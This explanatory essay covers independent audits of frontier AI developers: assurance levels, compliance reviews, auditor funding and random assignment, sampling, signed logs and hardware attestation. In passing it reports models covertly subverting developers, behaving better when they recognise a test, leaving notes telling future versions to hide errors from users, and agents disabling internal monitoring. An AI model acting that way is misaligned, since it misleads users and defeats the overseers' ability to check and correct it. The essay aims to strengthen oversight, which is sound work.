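Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors would compare what they find with the company's claims, the law and industry best practice. They warn that an auditor who tests one model carefully may still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, since much of the risk comes from the people and systems around the model.

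Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2, in the near term, for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

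*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes a narrower review, in which an outsider assesses only whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who conducts the review, what they read, how they judge compliance, what they publish, when they do it and how the findings affect the company's decisions. A company could start with the minimalist options, though any version would be easy to pass if the framework were vague.

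Apollo Research's work at OpenAI starts from particular claims. Mowshowitz quotes the four that Apollo will assess, all about "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke it do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

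One transcript of a model sabotaging its developer's work could refute the third claim, but Apollo would have to see every transcript to prove the claim. The fourth claim is about what would happen in the future, so in ISO/IEC's terms Apollo can validate it but not verify it.

Apollo Research also proposes "training-run assessments", which would examine how a model developed through intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. One reason Apollo gives for not testing only the final checkpoint is that a finished model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, a problem called evaluation awareness.

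The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, sees a more modest role for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's results, test a model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Confirming results includes repeating tests, checking whether a test measures the right thing, and examining the reasoning from results to conclusion. Developers would decide when outside help is useful and how deep it should go, and would provide "only the minimum information necessary". For tests that use different methods, the forum even accepts internal staff who are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work. Its report does not cover broader auditing or legal compliance.

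| Proposal | What outsiders would check | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' open letter | Models, serious incidents and company practices | As much as senior staff doing similar work |
| AI Assurance Levels | The whole company | More at each higher level |
| Compliance reviews | Whether the company follows its own framework | A range, from minimal to comprehensive |
| Apollo's pilot | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models, records and staff |
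| Industry view | The developer's tests and safeguards | The minimum necessary |

The disagreement over access is partly about who decides what an evaluator needs. Few people would give an evaluator a company's payroll to test whether a model can design a virus, but a developer that decides what the evaluator needs can also leave out records that would embarrass it.

Checking the whole company keeps a developer from offering only the claims it expects to pass, but starting with single claims lets a small team finish the job and report exactly what it found. An outside verifier could get some of both benefits by choosing the claims itself and checking different ones each year.

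Claims about what a company did also have an advantage over claims about how a model will behave. Records of past decisions can be false or incomplete, but their meaning does not change when the model is used by new people or in new settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents.

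### A claim that records could refute

Suppose a developer claims that it completed every safety review its framework required before the training run or release the review covered. Over a year, it made 500 decisions to start training or release a model. In ten cases it went ahead before the review was complete, and nobody outside the company knows this.

The verifier and the developer should first agree in writing on what would refute the claim. It would be refuted if the review was missing, finished after the training run began, or covered an earlier checkpoint when the framework required a new review for the later one.

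The words "training" and "release" also need definitions. Training might include a short run that adjusts an existing model for one customer, and release might include letting the company's own staff use a model. OpenAI had already released the model when it and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards the Preparedness Framework required. If the verifier settles such questions before it examines any files, the developer can't choose whichever interpretation makes it compliant. Some cases will still be ambiguous, and the verifier can count them separately.

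The claim is only about timing. A review that took ten minutes and finished an hour before release would satisfy it, so the verifier should not present a pass as evidence that the reviews were any good. But because the claim is so narrow, two competent verifiers with the same records should reach almost the same answer, as they could with a pollution reading in Gujarat.

### Appointing and paying the verifier

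Somebody other than the developer should hire the verifier. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies.

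An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors were qualified and move them to another company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. This would get the fund started quickly, but the forum belongs to the companies under assessment, so those companies should have no vote on which assessors the nonprofit hires.

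A voluntary fund still depends on its members. If five companies pay equal shares and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy would remove this threat. In the United States, listed companies must pay a fee that supports the PCAOB, although they still hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

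A levy needs a law to authorize it and a sensible base for calculating what each developer owes. A developer that rents its chips may have little capital spending, so the levy would also have to count what it spends on rent. Otherwise, two companies that trained equally powerful models could pay very different amounts.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposal for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, so private auditors should do the work under government oversight. But partisan influence could also reach the clearinghouse. A government that wanted a national company to beat foreign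 rivals might prefer a lenient auditor, just as the company would. Assigning auditors by public random draw would give officials less chance to act on that preference.

Voluntary participation is another weakness, because companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join. Insurers or government buyers could pressure them by asking for an audit, as Brundage and colleagues also suggest.

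Nonprofits are another source of money. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, though the nonprofits would still need Anthropic's permission.

### Drawing from a small pool

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of audit firms could do the job. Far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few can do so rigorously and securely. NTIA's *fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) reports that commenters made much the same point to the US government two years before the open letter, and it favours federal support for independent auditing.

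Suppose six organisations are qualified to examine a developer. Two have commercial business with it, one has recently hired several of its staff, and another is embedded at a rival, which leaves two. The draw is still random, but the developer knows that one of those two will come. It can praise them in public, offer their staff jobs, and learn how each works. With 20 candidates, this would take far more effort and be less likely to succeed.

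Relaxing the conflict rules would enlarge the pool, but might admit the people the draw was supposed to keep out. Requiring less expertise would often be better. Checking whether 100 reviews came before 100 decisions mostly means comparing dates, which a forensic accountant can do. An AI specialist could spend a few days explaining what a training run looks like in the company's records. If 30 accounting teams and six specialists were available, the assigning body could draw one team and one specialist separately. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest consortia and subcontracting for audits that need several kinds of knowledge.

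This would not help with Apollo's question of whether training rewarded subversion, which takes scarce skills to answer. For such work, the assigning body could draw individual researchers from several organisations instead of choosing one. It would also need rules for objections, because a developer might have a genuine reason to reject an evaluator, such as poor security. Publishing the number of rejections and the grounds for each would make it harder for a developer to keep objecting until it was assigned a friendlier evaluator.

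The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have, and published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Complete records

A random sample can only find decisions on the list it is drawn from. If the developer gives the verifier a list of 490 decisions and leaves out the ten that broke the rule, no sample will include a violation.

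The verifier should build its own list of training and release decisions from records kept for other purposes. A large training run occupies many chips for a long time, so it should appear in the software that schedules work on those chips and in bills for electricity or rented computing. Releases appear in public announcements and in the developer's code. If these sources show 503 decisions and the developer's list has 500, the verifier can ask about the other three.

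If the developer leaves out only five of the ten breaches, a random sample of 100 from the remaining 495 decisions has about a 68% chance of including at least one breach, compared with about 89.5% for a sample of the same size from the full list.

These records contain trade secrets, so developers will object to sharing them. A rival could use project names and the amount of computing behind each project to work out what is coming next. But the verifier can compare dates without seeing model weights or training methods. The developer could replace each project's name with a number, provided that it used the same number in every record and let the verifier see the real names behind a random selection. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest having only part of the team read it on site, or having an AI summarize it. A summary would protect the secrets, but somebody would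 also have to check the AI tool.

Outsiders with deep access could also steal secrets or bring in a compromised laptop. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends several layers of protection against insiders, cyberattacks and careless procedures. It adds that AI has no widely accepted standards for safe outside evaluation, while nuclear energy has international guidelines and national regulators. These security risks are a good reason to keep a verifier who is only checking review dates away from the weights, but not to withhold the dates.

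### Drawing the sample

The developer should hand over its final list before the verifier draws any numbers. Otherwise the developer could see which decisions the verifier had drawn and tidy up those files, or claim that an awkward decision was never on the list.

If ten of a developer's 500 decisions are breaches, a verifier that checks 100 decisions at random has about an 89.5% chance of finding at least one breach. A sample chosen by the developer may contain none, because the developer has 490 compliant decisions to choose from. This can happen without dishonesty, since a manager asked for 100 good examples would naturally pick the cases with the neatest paperwork.

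| Decisions checked at random | Chance of finding at least one of ten breaches | Chance of finding a single breach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 89.5% | 20% |
| 200 | 99.4% | 40% |

Sampling works well for detecting a habit of skipping reviews, but as the last column shows, it would probably miss one exceptional decision, which could be the release of the company's most dangerous model. The verifier should check every major release and sample the rest.

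If 14 of the 500 decisions had broken the rule, a random sample of 100 would miss them all only about 4% of the time. A verifier who found no violations in the sample could therefore report strong evidence that fewer than 14 decisions broke the rule. Confirming the developer's claim that every review was on time would require checking all 500.

The work would not be very expensive. If each file took four hours, 100 files would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person. At $400 an hour, that is $160,000, a small part of what a large developer would pay into Koivula and Tlaie's fund. Testing models can cost much more. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, report that several AI agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars in usage fees to run through one benchmark, not counting engineers' time.

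### Interviews

Staff may know about things that were never recorded, such as a "trial" run that started before the review and became the real one. The verifier should draw names from the teams behind the sampled decisions and talk to each person alone. The open letter calls for such candid one-to-one conversations, whereas in Apollo's pilot OpenAI selects the employees.

Interviewing more people also protects them from being identified. If the verifier interviews three engineers and then asks for the records of a particular weekend, their manager can guess who mentioned it. Guessing is much harder if the verifier interviews 30 and asks every team for records from a few weekends.

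Employees misremember dates, and some have grudges, so interviewing them is more useful for finding out where to look than for establishing what happened. If no record exists, the verifier can publish the conflict between the employee's account and the company's, leaving out details that would identify the source.

### Publishing the result

A useful report would give the size of the full list of decisions, the sources used to test that list, the sampling method, and the number of late or missing reviews. If two of 100 reviews were late, readers could then judge how serious that is. They would learn little about the 500 decisions from the phrase "substantially complied." The report should also list the ambiguous cases, refused requests and redactions, and name any earlier verifier that the developer dismissed.

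The GovAI paper lists damage to a company's reputation among the downsides of compliance reviews. Some of that damage is useful, since a company that expects it has a reason to finish its reviews on time. But if only one developer volunteered for a strict check, only its failures would be published, which would be unfair. Requiring the same check of every developer would solve this better than softening the reports. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

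They want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. For this claim, the report could state that it covers decisions up to 31 December under the current review process. If the developer replaced the process in March, readers would know that the finding did not cover the new process.

### Checking the first verifier

A second verifier should then recheck some of the first one's files, and neither should know in advance which files will be chosen. Of 100 decisions drawn at random, two would be breaches on average. If the first verifier saw both and hid them, a random recheck of 20 files would include at least one of them about 36% of the time, and a recheck of 50 files about 75% of the time. Whether that is enough to deter concealment depends on what the first verifier would gain and lose by it, as in the condition for truthful reporting.

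Rechecking the same files does not test whether the original list was complete. The second verifier should spend some of its time on the scheduling records and bills, and sample a few decisions that the first verifier never examined.

Planted errors could test a verifier's skill separately from its honesty. With the consent of the developer's board, a third body could add a few invented files showing late reviews. A verifier that missed them would need better methods, while one that mentioned them in its working notes but left them out of its report would have a problem with honesty. The planted files would have to look real, and someone would have to remove them before counting the actual breaches.

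### Instruments supplied by the inspected party

All these steps assume that the verifier can trust what its tools show. Arms-control experts have long worked on cases where it cannot. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle some nuclear warheads, and the country presents a sealed container that it says holds one. A radiation detector could help confirm this, but a detailed reading could also reveal how the weapon works.

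One answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the reading internally and shows only a green or red light. The host will not want to use the inspectors' device because it might secretly store the reading, and the inspectors will not trust the host's device because it might show green for an empty box. Britain and Norway, which began rehearsing such inspections together in 2007, tried to solve this problem by developing a device jointly.

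Random selection can help when the host supplies the devices. Suppose the host brings ten, one of which it has altered. The inspector dismantles five at random and uses one of the other five. The altered device has a 50% chance of being dismantled, a 40% chance of being left unused, and a 10% chance of being used without the inspector knowing.

| Devices altered, out of ten | Chance that the inspector finds one | Chance that the inspector uses an altered device undetected |
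|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

Dismantling more devices would not reduce the 10% chance that the inspector uses the altered one. If the inspector dismantled nine, the one left would still be the altered one 10% of the time, but the chance of catching the host would rise from 50% to 90%. To make the host less likely to succeed, the inspector needs more devices to choose from. With 100 devices and one altered, the chance of using the altered one would be 1%. If the inspector dismantled none, the host could alter all of them without being caught.

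The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise an alteration and will guard the chosen device until he uses it. It also assumes that the design has no flaw, since a design flaw would be in all ten devices and every one the inspector opened would look normal. Testing the device on one object that should turn the light green and another that should turn it red would catch simple faults, but not a hidden switch that the host operates later.

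AI evaluators routinely use tools supplied by the developer they are inspecting. METR and Redwood used OpenAI's own machines to examine its monitoring. An evaluator who tests a model through an API can't see which model is answering. The AI agents that search transcripts for evaluators may also come from the developer, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents need evaluation too. If an evaluator uses OpenAI's model to look for misconduct by OpenAI's models, it should plant known examples of misconduct in the transcripts and repeat part of the search with a competitor's model.

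An inspector who opens one warhead detector learns little about the wiring of another, but a short calculation can confirm that two copies of a program are identical. The calculation produces a *hash*, a string of characters that changes if even one letter of the program changes. An evaluator can therefore study one copy of a monitoring program and later check whether the copy in use has the same hash, if the evaluator can trust the computer that reports the hash.

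### Signed logs

A signed log uses the same kind of fingerprint to protect records. When a review finishes, the developer's system writes an entry and signs it with a secret digital key, so that others can confirm which key signed it. Each entry also contains the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

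This is not enough if the developer keeps the only copy, because it owns the key and could rewrite the entire chain. The developer should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the reviews, so sharing it doesn't expose trade secrets.

Suppose a training run started on 3 May and its review finished on 5 May. On 6 May a manager adds an entry dated 2 May saying that the review was complete. The outsider can detect the change because the new version does not match the fingerprint they already hold of the log as it stood on 2 May. To avoid detection, the manager would have had to enter the false statement on 2 May, before anyone knew how the review would turn out. That remains possible, because a signature shows that a statement has not changed since it was signed, but not that it is true.

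An unrecorded training run would not break the log's chain. The verifier still has to compare the log with scheduling records and bills, and ask staff whether the reviews happened.

A developer that uses AI agents may not know that one of its own records is false. UA.News reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that told future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents inside the company were able to disable monitoring. Logs that agents can write to or switch off might mislead both the developer and the verifier, so logging should run on a system that the agents can't reach.

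### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is meant to show what a computer ran. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a chip. When the chip loads a program, it calculates the program's fingerprint and signs it with that key. A verifier can then compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined.

This could help an evaluator who tests a model through an API. If the signed statement covered the model's weights as well as the software, the evaluator could confirm that the checkpoint it tested was the one the developer later released. It could also support the claim about reviews if the chips blocked any large training run that lacked a signed approval and reported every run they started.

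The verifier would still need to trust the chip's design and the secrecy of its key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements on an ordinary computer. Inspectors could buy or borrow chips at random and take them apart, like the five detectors, but an alteration in a modern chip can be extremely hard to see, and a weakness in the design would be in every chip. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, would be supplying the device used to check its claims, and an outside manufacturer would have an incentive to please the developer if it were a large customer.

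| Evidence | What it can establish | What the verifier still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log, with daily fingerprints held outside | Nobody changed or removed an entry after that day | The entry was true, and the log includes every decision |
| Hardware attestation | A chip with a valid key loaded a particular program | The chip and its key are sound, the program does what it should, and no other chips did the work |

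Attestation covers only the chips that take part in it, and the hardest part is accounting for the others. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and the developer has removed the reporting software from 1,000 of them. An inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If those chips are instead in a building that the developer never mentioned, the inspector will find none, just as nuclear inspectors in Iraq could not find the enrichment plant at Tarmiya by counting fuel at Tuwaitha. Purchase records, electricity use and suppliers' accounts would be better evidence of a hidden building than signed reports from the declared chips.

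Brundage and colleagues want charities, governments and AI companies to fund research that would make the two highest assurance levels feasible, and they want the leading developers to take part in early trials. Developers can send daily fingerprints of a review log without waiting for that research, because the methods are old and inexpensive. A developer that started now would give a future auditor a record that nobody could have rewritten after the audit began.
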